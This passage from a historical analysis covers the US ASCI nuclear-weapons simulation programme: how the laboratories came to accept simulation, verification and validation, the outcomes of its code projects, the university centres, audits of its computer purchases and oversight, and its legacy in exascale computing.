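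Reis and Weigand brought another practice from DARPA, the principal investigators' meeting. ASCI's project leaders met for about three days, twice a year at first and later once a year, to present unfinished work to each other and to headquarters. They met in secure buildings so they could discuss classified results. Colleagues asked questions, some of them pointed, and managers could redirect a project before it had gone too far. To make the meetings attractive, the organisers held one at a ski resort in Utah and another on an Air Force base in California, where the scientists watched a missile launch.

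The laboratories remained rivals under ASCI. Los Alamos and Livermore had both expected to get the first machine, which went to Sandia after the meeting at Bishop's Lodge. Ending the rivalry would have hurt the weapons programme, because two laboratories using the same program would make the same mistakes. ASCI avoided most of this danger. The laboratories shared machines, message-passing software and drawing tools, but Livermore and Los Alamos each kept writing their own weapons programs.

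### What changed the sceptics' minds?

In the 1980s the weapons laboratories insisted that they could not vouch for ageing weapons without tests. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who moved to the town of Livermore in 1987 to study its weapons scientists, describes how they gave up that position in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*

In May 1993 Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, called the laboratory directors to Washington to argue for the 15 tests that Congress still allowed. She also invited three physicists who favoured a ban: Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore weapons designer, Sidney Drell of Stanford and Frank von Hippel of Princeton. The two sides argued in front of her for two days. Gusterson interviewed ten people who were there. Their accounts differ, but all agree that the directors did badly. On the second afternoon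 one director offered to keep the weapons reliable without tests if the laboratories received the same resources as before.

The offer came before anyone had simulated a whole weapon in three dimensions, so evidence about simulation cannot have prompted it. The directors had lost the argument over testing, and the laboratories had an obvious interest in their own survival.

Doubts about simulation continued after ASCI began. In 1996 Paul Robinson, Sandia's director, told a House committee that scientists still did not understand the physical principles behind some aspects of nuclear explosions. In a report that year, Floyd Spence, the committee's chairman, used the remark to question whether a computer could simulate those aspects at all.

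Many designers agreed with Spence. Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, recalled in Discover's *Testing Nuclear Weapons is More Important Than Ever* that his designers were "extremely skeptical, even to the point of being very negative". He told them that was "too damn bad".

Larzelere describes a gentler process. Nowak and John Hopson of Los Alamos were both weapons scientists, and once they joined the executive committee, designers had someone who could discuss their work in detail. Principal investigators' meetings gave critics a place to object. But Larzelere thinks most people changed their minds because ASCI delivered working machines and programs. Bruce Tarter, Livermore's director and an early sceptic, told him in 2005 that the effect on the laboratory had been "great". Bruce Goodwin, who ran Livermore's weapons work, said it had "opened up the thought process of the designers".

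These men managed a laboratory that had the fastest computer in the world because of ASCI, so they had reason to be pleased. Their testimony is good evidence that designers had come to use the simulations, but it doesn't show whether the simulations were right. ASCI spent a lot of money trying to find that out.

### Solving the equations right, and solving the right equations

*Verification* is the search for errors in how a simulation solves its equations, and *validation* is the search for anything important that the equations leave out.

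Larzelere explains simulation with the story of Galileo dropping cannonballs from the Leaning Tower of Pisa, and the same example can show how verification works. Without air, a ball falls 44.1 metres in three seconds. Suppose a simple program calculates the fall in steps of a tenth of a second, moving the ball during each step at the speed it had when the step began. Because the ball is always speeding up, the program gets too short a distance, 42.6 metres. With steps half as long it gets 43.4 metres, and the error halves from about 1.5 metres to about 0.7, as it should with this method. If the error did not halve, the programmer would know that there was a mistake in the program. This check is verification, and it requires no experiment.

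If someone drops a feather, the program still gives 44.1 metres, to any precision we want, but that answer is badly wrong because the program ignores air. Only an experiment can show this, and comparing the program's results with an experiment is called validation.

Weapons simulation programs are far harder to verify, since nobody knows the exact answer to most of the problems they solve. Programmers test them on simpler problems with known answers, check that they conserve quantities such as energy, and compare one program with another. ASCI's teams also reran a set of test problems every night to catch new mistakes. *Computational Science Demands a New Paradigm* (Post and Votta, 2005) cites studies that found about seven faults per 1,000 lines in scientific programs written in Fortran. At that rate, a 300,000-line weapons program would contain about 2,100 faults.

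According to Larzelere, ASCI's managers made verification and validation a separate part of the programme in 1997, after weapons scientists persuaded them that it needed more money. Post and Votta write that ASCI recognised the importance of this work from the beginning. Both are probably right. Steve Berggren's 1994 plan had already warned that existing physics models could not make reliable predictions without nuclear tests to check them, but ASCI had no separate effort to deal with the problem until its managers reworked the whole budget in 1997.

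The laboratories' best evidence was their archive of more than 1,000 tests. One of ASCI's goals for 2001 was to simulate the explosion of a complete weapon and compare the calculated yields of both stages with those from a real test.

The old programs agreed with those tests partly because designers had adjusted them to fit, using what Randy Christensen of Livermore called "knobs". Agreement produced by adjusting a program is not evidence that its physics is right.

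Post and Votta consider predicting an experiment's result beforehand a much better check on a program than matching it afterwards. The archive of nuclear tests cannot provide such a check. A team could adjust its program to half of the tests and try to predict the rest, but the results have been on file for decades and the experienced designers know them.

The laboratories can also check their simulations against new experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The large laser at Livermore, the National Ignition Facility, compresses tiny capsules of fusion fuel. Its former director predicted that by late 2012 it would reach ignition, meaning that a capsule would release more energy than the laser had delivered to it. But the Energy Department reported that year that the capsules were producing less energy than in the simulations, and the laser did not reach ignition until December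 2022. The comparison with weapons is unfair in one respect, because weapons programs can be checked against data from a thousand tests. But it shows how wrong experts can be when they use a program outside the range of their data.

Post and Votta stress that a program can be validated only for particular problems, and that its users must then estimate how far they can trust it on similar ones. Zimmerman and Dorn, in *Computer Simulation and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, expected that designers could use ASCI's programs and the test archive to produce new weapons, provided the designs stayed close to ones that had already worked in tests. Ageing, which ASCI was created to study, also slowly moves existing weapons away from the condition in which the laboratories tested them.

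### Eight years of work in three and a half

Before ASCI, one main author and perhaps a few helpers would write a weapons code, and staff called the results "hero codes". The new codes were too complex for that, so the laboratories set up much larger teams. Some members worked on the physics, others on dividing the simulated weapon into cells or on testing the software.

Douglass Post, a physicist at Los Alamos, and his colleague Richard Kendall studied how six of these projects at Livermore and Los Alamos had fared. Post later summarised the study with Votta, an engineer at Sun Microsystems, and they gave the projects bird names to keep them anonymous.

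| Project | What happened | Outcome by 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Egret, Jabiru | Began well before ASCI, with strong leaders and support | Met every milestone |
| Hawk, Kite | Began in mid-1996 and missed their first milestones | Starting to succeed, after managers set more realistic goals |
| Finch | Tried to combine three existing programs | Stopped |
| Gull | Turned into an overambitious computer science project | Stopped |

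A third of the projects succeeded on time, a third succeeded late and a third failed. This was good enough for ASCI, which had always intended to cut the number of projects to three or four. Several projects were working towards the same goals and the programme did not need all of them to succeed, which helps to explain how official accounts can list one milestone after another as met.

Post was blunter in a 2004 talk, *Lessons Learned from ASCI*. He said Los Alamos had spent more than half of its money for writing programs on a project with a large element of computer science research, and had lost about $100 million. The project was presumably Gull. Post wrote that two of five projects met their first milestone, but his table shows two of six. His text probably leaves out a project that had failed despite eight years of work, since he blamed all the failures on a lack of time.

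Post thought that a team needed about eight years to write a three-dimensional weapons program, and he estimated the time from the program's size. One successful program at Los Alamos had 314,000 lines:

1. Software engineers measure how much a program does in "function points". Post assumed 107 lines of Fortran for each point, so this program had about 2,900.
2. In industry, the number of months a program takes is roughly its function points raised to the power 0.47. For 2,900 points, that is 42 months, or 3.5 years.
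3. Post multiplied this by 1.6, because the physics was complicated, much of the work was classified and the computers kept changing. That gives 5.7 years.
4. He added about a year for hiring people, getting their security clearances and training them, which makes 6.7 years.

His estimates for the six projects ranged from 6.6 to 8.7 years. They depend heavily on the factor of 1.6, which was his own judgement. Without it, the estimate for this program would still be about four and a half years, and ASCI's managers gave the newer teams three and a half.

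According to Post, managers also changed the requirements six months before the deadline. When the teams missed it, the laboratories blamed them and in some cases punished them. He said this had "devastated" morale and that the teams were only then starting to recover.

By contrast, James Peery, who ran ASCI at Los Alamos after 2002, told Larzelere that he thought the milestones had gone particularly well and had produced "an incredible amount of work and commitment". The two men may have been describing different periods. Peery had spent the previous 12 years at Sandia, whose projects Post and Kendall did not study. He moved to Los Alamos in the year that ASCI, partly in response to Post and Kendall's findings, revised its milestones.

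Post's advice was mostly about management. Successful projects built on earlier programs, based their schedules on the requirements, looked for risks early and worked closely with the designers who would use the result. They put better physics ahead of new computer science and used proven programming methods. Unsuccessful projects did less of this.

The advice is sensible, but six projects are too few to show which parts of it mattered most. Both projects that met every milestone had good leaders and a long head start, so the effects of leadership and extra time are impossible to separate. Good leadership is also easier to recognise in a project that has already succeeded. The finding about schedules is stronger because it does not depend on anyone's opinion of a team.

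### Did simulation preserve judgement or replace it?

Sociologists use the term *tacit knowledge* for skills that are hard to write down and that people learn by working alongside others. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons depend heavily on it. In The Independent, they recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join wartime Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually had several thousand staff, many of them doing engineering that the physicists had underestimated. If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, a laboratory that stops designing and testing can lose the ability to make weapons even if it keeps every document.

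According to Laura McNamara, a scientist at Los Alamos might spend a thirty-year career designing, testing and refining devices, and many found it hard to adjust when the cycle ended. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), a paper from Sandia, describes an "often heated" debate in the laboratories over how to keep confidence in the weapons without that cycle.

Gusterson found that nuclear tests at Livermore had evaluated scientists as much as weapons, because younger designers learned by working on the tests and everyone's standing depended on the results. He thinks stockpile stewardship gave the laboratory new ways to train and rank its staff. Senior managers told him that the weapons' reliability ultimately depends on expert judgement, and that experiments and simulations now build and test that judgement as nuclear tests once did.

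On this view, simulation is a training ground, and its main danger is overconfidence. In 1995 a senior designer told Gusterson that an inexperienced colleague with a simulation program was like a drunk driver, wrongly sure of his judgement. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports similar worries among older designers. In *Simulation and Its Discontents* (2009), she argues that simulations demand immersion, and ASCI built equipment to provide it. Los Alamos had a room where projectors covered the walls, floor and ceiling with a simulation, so a scientist could seem to stand inside it.

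Turkle also fears that simulation makes it easier for designers to forget what their weapons do, but this point seems weaker because most designers still working in the 1990s had never seen a nuclear explosion in the open air. The United States had moved its tests underground in 1963.

Kidder's objection was more practical. He had wanted the laboratories to replace old weapons with exact copies of tested designs, much as Russia does. The laboratories instead refurbish their weapons, which gradually change, and rely on scientists to judge whether the changes are harmless. Kidder's method would need less judgement but also factories that could reproduce old parts and materials exactly.

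Simulation has not replaced designers' judgement, and the refurbishment programme depends heavily on that judgement, but the way to check it has changed. Designers told Gusterson that they were confident because experiments agreed with simulations and because the designers agreed with one another. But people who have learned from the same programs may agree because they share a mistake, and no nuclear test will now expose it.

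Most of the veterans who once provided an independent check are gone. Someone who joined a laboratory at 30 in the last year of testing is now about 64. The best remaining safeguard is probably the old rivalry between Livermore and Los Alamos, because they can still check each other's weapons with different programs.

### The university centres

Because weapons simulations are secret, outside scientists could not review them. ASCI therefore paid universities to work on similarly difficult problems whose results they could publish. In December 1996, representatives of more than 40 universities came to a meeting about the competition, and about 80 short proposals followed. The department chose five centres in July 1997.

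| University | What its centre simulated |
|---|---|
| Stanford | Gas turbine engines |
| California Institute of Technology | Explosives and other materials struck by shock waves |
| Chicago | Exploding stars |
| Utah | Explosives in fires |
| Illinois at Urbana-Champaign | Solid-fuel rockets |

Each centre received $4 million to $5 million a year for at least five years and could run its programs on ASCI's computers. Together the centres cost at most $25 million a year, about 3% of ASCI's budget in 2001. ASCI also funded thirteen smaller university projects, but ended their funding early when money ran short.

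The university centres ran into the same difficulties as the laboratories. Their simulations had to cover very small and very large scales at once, which required physicists, engineers and computer scientists from separate departments to work together. Professors and students could not maintain such large programs alone, so the centres hired full-time programmers. Every autumn, a seven-member panel reviewed each centre, and five of the panel's members came from outside the national laboratories. Dick Watson, who helped run the alliances at Livermore, told Larzelere that universities were always tempted to go back to working in single disciplines and that "the reviews pull them back".

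By 2005 all five centres had working simulations. Chicago's program, FLASH, modelled a runaway nuclear reaction on the surface of a star, and *Physics Today* put an image of the simulation on its cover. Larzelere reports that all five universities set up teaching programmes in computational simulation. In 2006 the department held a competition for a new round of centres.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that opposed much of the stewardship programme, objected that the centres drew campuses into weapons work. ASCI's side replied that the research was unclassified and that none of the five centres was simulating a weapon. *Does the U.S. Science-Based Stockpile Stewardship Program Pose a Proliferation Threat?*, a paper by Paine and McKinzie of the Council's staff, discusses the university alliances as part of the wider question of whether stewardship could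 help nuclear weapons spread. A shorter version appeared in 1998.

That answer is true but deals with only part of the objection. In 1996 Weigand gave three reasons for working with universities: the laboratories could not solve the problems alone, ASCI wanted a broad consensus that simulation was a proper way to ensure confidence in the stockpile, and universities could "help train the next generation of stockpile stewards". The last two would support the weapons programme whatever the subject of the research, and a professor who opposed nuclear weapons could reasonably have refused the money on those grounds.

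The worry about proliferation is harder to assess. Publishing methods for simulating explosives makes them available to every government. But if MacKenzie and Spinardi are right about how much weapons design depends on experience, a published program would be of limited use to another country without its own tests to check it against.

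## Was the programme captured by the laboratories and suppliers it paid?

A public programme has been captured when its stated purpose comes second to the interests of the institutions or suppliers it pays. ASCI was an obvious candidate for capture because the laboratories estimated how much computing they needed, helped choose the companies that supplied it, and lent the department some of the staff who supervised the spending.

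Capture could have taken several forms. The laboratories could have used ASCI mainly to keep themselves in business, and computer companies could have used it to sell machines that nobody needed. Everyone involved could have pursued teraflop/s for its own sake. The officials and reviewers who checked the programme could have been too close to it to judge it properly. The evidence against the computer companies is thin, but there is strong evidence, dating from 1998 to 2021, that the checks were weak.

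### Saving the laboratories

The laboratories' interest in ASCI was openly acknowledged. Reis recalled that he had to "save the Laboratories" and that the test ban gave him the reason. In a 1992 proposal for a Numerical Test Site, quoted by Larzelere, Christensen promised that the site would help maintain Livermore's "unique role in the nation".

The laboratories also had political leverage, because Clinton would have struggled to win support for a test ban if their directors had opposed it. In 1993 one director offered to do without tests in return for undiminished resources. Later the directors had to report every year on whether testing needed to resume. This arrangement could protect the laboratories' budgets without anyone making a threat.

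Congress also gave ASCI more than the administration requested. In June 1995 Larzelere told ASCI staff in a newsletter that the House National Security Committee wanted to add $40 million to the requested $45 million, and ASCI eventually received the full $85 million. The same committee cut a programme for sharing laboratory technology with industry to $25 million, and some of that programme's staff and projects moved to ASCI. Larzelere hoped for good news from a Senate committee whose chairman, Pete Domenici, represented New Mexico, the home of Los Alamos and Sandia.

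For several years Congress gave ASCI more than the president asked for. Larzelere credits the programme's clear vision. But a year later Floyd Spence, who chaired the House committee, publicly doubted that a computer could replace a nuclear test. Supporters of a test ban needed a substitute for tests, and opponents wanted laboratories strong enough to resume them, so both sides had a reason to fund the programme.

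Saving the laboratories was also part of the stated purpose. In November 1994, Callan, Cornwall and colleagues quoted the defence act that required the department to preserve the country's competence in nuclear weapons. The quotation appears in *Science Based Stockpile Stewardship*, their report for JASON, a group of mostly university scientists who advise the government on defence. If Congress had asked for the laboratories to survive, a programme that kept them going was doing its job, and Reis's remark is weak evidence of capture. A more useful question is whether the laboratories' interests changed how ASCI spent its money.

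Laboratory staff accounted for about $1.9 billion (57%) of the $3.3 billion that ASCI spent or planned to spend in fiscal years 2000 to 2004, according to Schwitters and colleagues' briefing slides for a 2003 JASON review. Larzelere's figure for people is much higher, at over 80%, presumably because it includes researchers elsewhere. A programme that has to write enormous simulation programs needs a large staff, so the share alone is weak evidence that the laboratories captured it.

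The location of the machines is better evidence. ASCI had planned for the laboratories to share one machine of each generation, but each laboratory got its own series. Schwitters and colleagues list the department's budget for every large machine from 1996 to 2008, including planned spending. Livermore's share of the money for machines with a known supplier was 53%, Los Alamos's was 32% and Sandia's was 15%. The next two planned machines were for Los Alamos in 2007 and Sandia in 2008.

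The laboratories divided each machine by reserving some of its nodes for each laboratory. The reviewers accepted that this was fair, but as a result a machine built for huge problems spent much of its time on smaller ones. They suggested having a director, advised by a committee, award time to the most important work, as particle accelerator facilities do.

The programme had good reasons to spread its machines among the three laboratories, since remote work on secret problems was difficult and each laboratory needed staff who knew how to run large computers. But the reviewers thought that a petaflop/s machine, ten times as fast as ASCI's original goal, might have to serve all three. The laboratories' wish for equal treatment probably left the programme with somewhat less computing power, and it is the clearest sign that their interests shaped its purchases.

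### Did the laboratories buy more than they could use?

In 1998 John Kasich, chairman of the House Budget Committee, had GAO find out how much the Department of Energy used the supercomputers it already had. GAO collected usage data from seven national laboratories, including civilian ones such as Lawrence Berkeley, for *Department of Energy Does Not Effectively Manage Its Supercomputers* (1998). It counted a machine as a supercomputer if it was on the Top500 list in the year the laboratory acquired it. The laboratories had 42 supercomputers, with about 17% of the world's supercomputing capacity.

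The auditors found that processors were in use for an average of 59% of the available time in 1997, with individual laboratories ranging from 31% to 75%. The unused capacity was about 1.7 teraflop/s, nearly as much as Red's total, and the department planned to add another 1 teraflop/s in 1998. Fewer than 5% of the jobs on the largest machines used more than half of the processors, although the department had justified buying those machines by the need to run very large jobs.

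The department objected that processor time was only one measure of use. A job can fill a machine's memory while many processors are idle, so older supercomputers were effectively full at about 70% of their processor time and massively parallel ones at a lower figure. The department added that the few large jobs on Red accounted for over 80% of that machine's use.

GAO replied that Red was busy only 43% of the time. Large jobs made up 80% of that use, or about 34% of the available time. As much as 57% of the available time was free for other work. The auditors agreed that their measure was imperfect, but nobody they spoke to could suggest a better one. They had asked for use nearer the 70% to 75% that some of the department's own laboratories achieved, not 100%.

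The department was right that counting jobs treats a ten-minute test the same as a week-long simulation. Some idle time is unavoidable on a machine that runs very large jobs. If two jobs each need 60% of the processors, they have to run one after the other, and 40% of the machine sits idle unless there are enough small jobs to fill the gap. Red had also been running at Sandia only since the middle of 1997, when few weapons programs could use it.

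The auditors had a stronger case on sharing. Lawrence Berkeley's machines had the highest rate of use because researchers around the country could use them. The department argued that secrecy made it hard to open the weapons computers to others, but its contract required Red to be able to switch between classified and unclassified work in under 30 minutes. In its plans, ASCI also promised outside users 10% of the capacity of such machines.

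Larzelere concedes that the criticism was "not without basis". His best reply is that ASCI needed a teraflop/s computer to learn how to program one. He also blames the complaint about idle machines on people who resisted the move to massively parallel computers, but that explanation is hard to apply to the auditors, who took no side on design.

The machines arrived before the programs that needed them, but the programs followed, and by 2003 the complaint had reversed. Schwitters and colleagues found that users wanted about twice as much computing as ASCI could supply. Work on a single warhead, the W80, would have occupied the whole of White for a year: 51 days for two-dimensional calculations, 153 for three-dimensional ones and 153 for studies of the warhead's safeguards against unauthorised use.

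### Did IBM capture Livermore?

The 2003 budget figures also allow a breakdown of the money by company. The table covers the eight large machines. The figures for later years were still plans, and IBM's share of that planned spending shrank when Livermore renegotiated the price of Purple.

| Company | Fiscal years 1996 to 2003 ($ million) | Share | Including plans to 2008 ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
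| IBM | 251 | 40% | 515 | 53% |
| Compaq, later Hewlett-Packard | 165 | 26% | 193 | 20% |
| Silicon Graphics | 122 | 20% | 122 | 13% |
| Intel | 56 | 9% | 56 | 6% |
| Cray Inc. | 31 | 5% | 90 | 9% |

IBM received more money than any other supplier, but all of it came through Livermore. Los Alamos bought its machines from Silicon Graphics and Compaq, and Sandia bought its machines from Intel and Cray. No company sold these machines to more than one laboratory, and IBM lost the competition for Q, so any capture by IBM would have been limited to Livermore.

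Livermore and IBM were close. Livermore's staff spent time with IBM's developers in Poughkeepsie, New York, and knew whom to call when something broke. Nick Donofrio of IBM told Larzelere that the two sides "never stopped talking" and were "one-minded". Livermore also bought White without a new competition. Its programs moved easily from one IBM machine to the next, which gave it a reason to stay with IBM each time.

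Livermore did not behave like a customer that IBM controlled. It refused to accept ASCI White until IBM had repaired it, and it renegotiated the price of ASCI Purple so hard that IBM's executives complained.

A shortage of other bidders was a more serious danger. *U.S. National Security Community Needs to Address Major Speed Bump Ahead*, an undated talk by Seager, who negotiated with IBM for Livermore, lists "vendor choices decreasing" among the problems with ASCI's approach, along with cost, power and space. By 2006 three of the five companies in the table had left the business, lost their independence or gone bankrupt. Livermore kept buying its largest machines from IBM until Sierra, in 2018. It then chose the company that had taken over Cray to build El Capitan, which shows that it could still change suppliers after two decades with IBM.

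### Teraflop/s for their own sake

In its report on the 2003 budget, the Senate's appropriations committee accepted that ASCI was important to stewardship but suspected that the purchases reflected an "insufficiently justified, desire to aggressively acquire larger and faster computing assets". It ordered two studies, one of which became the National Research Council's report on supercomputing and the other JASON's 2003 review.

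Schwitters and colleagues told the department that peak speed was "not truly representative of capability". ASCI's programs ran at between 0.5% and 15% of peak. On Blue Mountain, PARTISN, a program that follows particles such as neutrons through a weapon, reached 13%, and SAGE, the fluid program that later ran slowly on Q, reached 4%. Such programs fetch or store about three numbers in memory for every arithmetic operation, so the processors mostly wait for data. The reviewers still used peak speed in their calculations because they had no better single measure.

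The reviewers distinguished between *capability*, the most computing power that a single job can use, and *capacity*, the total available for all jobs. A programme that sets out to buy the fastest machine in the world is buying capability. The reviewers agreed that ASCI needed some, and expected it to need a petaflop/s within ten years. But the larger shortage was in capacity, which ASCI could buy much more cheaply as Linux clusters. These cost about $1 million per teraflop/s in 2003 and would probably cost half that by 2005, compared with about $2.3 million per teraflop/s for Purple at its original price.

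Schwitters and colleagues worked out an alternative to the department's plan to show what a better balance might look like. It kept Red Storm and Purple, replaced the separate machines for Los Alamos and Sandia with one shared machine, and added clusters and research on new designs. Speeds in the table are peak totals for all of ASCI's large machines, in teraflop/s.

| Fiscal year | Computing the laboratories said they needed | Department's plan | Budget ($ million) | Alternative | Budget ($ million) |
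|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 343 | 160 | 153 | 220 | 143 |
| 2006 | 565 | 160 | 162 | 333 | 142 |
| 2007 | 631 | 360 | 148.5 | 453 | 106.5 |
| 2008 | 923 | 490 | 109.5 | 746 | 122.5 |

Over the four years, the alternative would have supplied about 50% more computing for about 10% less money. Part of the saving came from deferring payments for the shared machine to 2009, and the reviewers stressed that their figures were only illustrative. Clusters could not have replaced all the big machines, since the largest cluster that seemed feasible in 2003 would have had a peak of 5 to 10 teraflop/s. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that the programme got less useful work done because it pursued very fast machines.

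The estimates of need deserve some suspicion too. James Peery of Los Alamos and Jim Rathkopf of Livermore presented them after long discussions with weapons designers. They rise from 106 teraflop/s in 2004 to 923 in 2008, doubling about every 15 months, faster than chips were improving. The reviewers found the estimates hard to check. They pointed out that some of the work came from Cold War requirements, such as proving that a warhead would survive an enemy's nuclear-armed missile defences, and advised the department to review whether those requirements still made sense.

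The contracts set minimums for memory and network speed as well as peak speed, and Livermore accepted a slower Purple to save money. The programme followed much of the advice on capacity, although clusters did not get their own budget line until 2007. The headline target for peak speed distorted ASCI's purchases for some years, but the programme was able to correct the problem.

### Who checked the programme?

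The department supervised ASCI from a small headquarters office in Washington, and people from the laboratories helped to run it. Weigand, its first director, came from Sandia. Each laboratory also sent staff on temporary assignment. Larzelere describes them as a crucial source of technical knowledge, and they probably were, since few people outside the laboratories knew both weapons and parallel computers. But their permanent employers were spending the money they helped to oversee, which would have made it hard for them to be strict about the budget.

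Some of the early reviews asked easy questions. Greg Mello, an activist writing for a group that campaigned against Livermore's weapons work, argued in *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers* (Mello, 1995) that JASON was too close to the department to be independent, and that the department had not asked JASON's 1994 study which stewardship projects were essential or which gave the best value for money. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because Sidney Drell, the study's chairman, whom Mello singled out, had argued against the laboratory directors over testing the year before. The second is stronger, because even an independent reviewer is limited by a narrow brief.

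Later reviews had the same weakness. According to Larzelere, JASON examined ASCI itself in the summer of 1996, after the laboratories had presented the technical problems, and concluded that the programme was on a good path. In October 1998 Reis appointed a panel under Venkatesh Narayanamurti of Harvard and asked whether ASCI's technical objectives were "properly aligned" with the shift away from testing. The panel, which had little time, agreed that they were but had reservations about the balance of research. In 2003, when the Senate wanted to know whether the purchases were based on real requirements, the department added its own question about the risks of delaying them. The reviewers reported that a delay would be risky, but they also criticised the balance of the purchases.

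A 1998 audit found that no person or office in the Department of Energy knew how many supercomputers it had, what they cost or how much they were used. Until September 1995, the department collected usage data and required laboratories to consider sharing a machine before buying a new one. It dropped both requirements to cut paperwork, just as ASCI was about to start spending. The Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996 required agencies to justify computer purchases as investments, but the department left decisions about scientific computers to the offices that wanted them, on the grounds that the machines were research "tools".

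In 1999 the General Accounting Office reviewed ASCI alone. It found that the programme's strategic plan was out of date and that managers had prepared annual plans only sporadically. They reported achievements each year, but few milestones had a definition of success, so the auditors could not tell which of several hundred the programme had met or which still mattered. The department did not track costs by project, so its accounts would not have shown a loss like the $100 million that Post blamed on one failed project at Los Alamos.

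The two audits also make the growth in costs look worse. Officials had blamed the 1995 decision to seek a complete test ban for the rise in the estimate to 2001 from $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion. That decision cannot easily explain the later increase between the audits. In July 1998 the auditors reported a cost of about $4 billion for the 15 years to 2010, and eleven months later the figure was $5.2 billion for the nine years to 2004. Either the plans had grown again or the earlier estimate was already out of date, and both would support the auditors' complaint about weak cost estimating.

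The two reports led to the following changes.

| What the auditors recommended | What the department did |
|---|---|
| Put all supercomputers through one review, with a written case, usage data and a look at sharing (1998) | Kept a separate review for scientific computers, run by the offices that bought them |
| Treat ASCI as a "strategic system", with oversight at the highest level (1998 and 1999) | Refused, because it considered the existing oversight sufficient |
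| Set up proper planning and progress tracking (1999) | Agreed, and introduced criteria for critical milestones, annual plans and quarterly reports |
| Track costs by project (1999) | Refused, because research needed flexible budgets |

The General Accounting Office (GAO) later marked its 1998 recommendations "Closed – Implemented", and did the same for those of 1999, including the ones the department had rejected. But in its notes on the first recommendation, GAO called the department's action "not fully responsive", because the offices approving purchases still had "a vested interest" in them. The status labels therefore overstate how fully the department did what the auditors asked.

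### El Capitan

The same problem turned up again two decades later, when Congress asked the auditors, by then called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to review how the programme was buying El Capitan, Livermore's $600 million successor to Sierra. The buyer was the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that has run the weapons programme since 2000. GAO's *NNSA Could Improve Program Management Processes for System Acquisitions* (2021) examined the analysis of alternatives, the study in which an agency compares ways of meeting a need before choosing one.

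The auditors used their own best practices to rate the analysis on four qualities, with a five-step scale from "not met" to "fully met". The analysis partially met the standard for being comprehensive, but only minimally met the standards for being well documented, unbiased and credible. NNSA had decided to buy a supercomputer before it began the analysis, and the selection criteria seemed to have been written to fit the option it preferred. The contractor in charge of the purchase also carried out the analysis, although NNSA's own policy called for someone independent.

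This does not show that El Capitan was the wrong machine, and an independent study might well have chosen it too. The auditors were judging the process, and they found that NNSA was following all the practices they checked in another part of it, the monitoring of the project's progress. But there were real alternatives to compare, such as a smaller machine with more clusters, longer use of Sierra, or time on a computer at one of the department's civilian laboratories. The people best able to compare them mostly work for the laboratories, which makes an independent analysis hard to organise and also explains why the auditors wanted one.

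GAO recommended that NNSA give future analyses to an independent body and explain any departure from best practice. NNSA generally agreed, unlike the department in 1998.

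## What did ASCI pass on to exascale machines and AI computing?

El Capitan, the Livermore computer whose purchase GAO criticised in 2021, is a direct descendant of ASCI's machines. The Energy Department paid companies to develop missing parts years in advance and then ordered a computer that did not yet exist, much as ASCI had done in the 1990s. ASCI's link to AI computing is looser. AI companies use some software that ASCI paid for and several techniques that the weapons laboratories used early and on a large scale, but their chips, data centres and learning methods came from elsewhere. These companies now spend so much that the laboratories have begun to rely on them for computing power.

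### Five rounds of development contracts

In 2008 Roadrunner, which IBM built for Los Alamos, became the first computer to pass one petaflop/s on Linpack. The next goal was an exaflop/s, or 1,000 petaflop/s, and the main obstacle was electricity. Roadrunner used about 2.3 megawatts. A machine 1,000 times as fast and no more efficient would have needed 2,300 megawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors.

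For decades, smaller transistors ran at lower voltages, so each new chip could do more without using more power. That stopped in the mid-2000s, so the department's Office of Science, which supports unclassified research, and the weapons programme paid companies to look for other ways to save power, such as moving data over shorter distances. The table uses figures from the Exascale Computing Project's *“Forward” Projects Boost U.S. Leadership in Advanced Computing and Artificial Intelligence*.

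| Round | Year | Government money ($ million) | Companies | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastForward | 2012 | 62.5 | AMD, IBM, Intel, NVIDIA, Whamcloud | Processors, memory and storage |
| DesignForward | 2013 | 25.4 | AMD, Cray, IBM, Intel, NVIDIA | Networks |
| FastForward 2 | 2014 | 99.2 | AMD, Cray, IBM, Intel, NVIDIA | Memory and complete nodes |
| DesignForward 2 | 2015 | 10 | AMD, Cray, IBM, Intel | Whole systems |
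| PathForward | 2017 | over 260 | AMD, Cray, HPE, IBM, Intel, NVIDIA | Turning designs into products |

The last round, in 2017, reused the name of ASCI's PathForward contracts. The method was similar, but the sums were larger. The five rounds came to about $457 million, a quarter of the price of the three exascale machines, which Reed and colleagues put at roughly $600 million each, while ASCI's first PathForward contracts were worth only about 6% of its planned spending on computers. Still, the 2017 round cost about $87 million a year, well below the $140 million a year that the National Research Council had thought necessary to keep two makers of custom machines in business.

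Companies had to pay at least 40% of the cost of their projects, and in return they kept the intellectual property. In the 2017 round they put in more than $170 million. Hal Finkel, who directs computing research at the department, told the Exascale Computing Project that it wanted technologies that were "first of a kind but not one of a kind". A company that has to pay 40% of the cost has little reason to propose a product it doesn't expect to sell. But cost sharing doesn't solve the problem with ASCI's gap analysis, because a company can still collect up to 60% of the cost of work it would have done anyway.

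The laboratories also gave the companies "proxy apps", small programs that imitate the calculations and memory use of much larger ones. Engineers could run these on simulations of chips that had not yet been built. This was particularly useful for weapons work because the companies could not see most of the real programs.

Several products of these contracts reached the market. Cray's Slingshot network, developed partly under DesignForward and PathForward, connects all three exascale machines, and the storage system on Argonne's Aurora also came out of the contracts. IBM and NVIDIA each took part in at least four of the five rounds, but neither supplied the main processors for any of the three machines. Bronis de Supinski of Livermore, who led PathForward's technical work, accepts that such research may never end up in a machine. The Exascale Computing Project argues that the research still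 made the bids more competitive. That is plausible, but most of the evidence is testimony from people who ran the contracts or received the money.

### From Sierra to El Capitan

In 2014 Livermore bought its next large machine through CORAL, a joint purchase with two civilian laboratories, Oak Ridge and Argonne. The laboratories shared the work of buying but each got its own machine, whereas ASCI had tried to make laboratories share computers. The Department of Energy also insisted on two different designs, as ASCI had done when it bought both Red and Blue.

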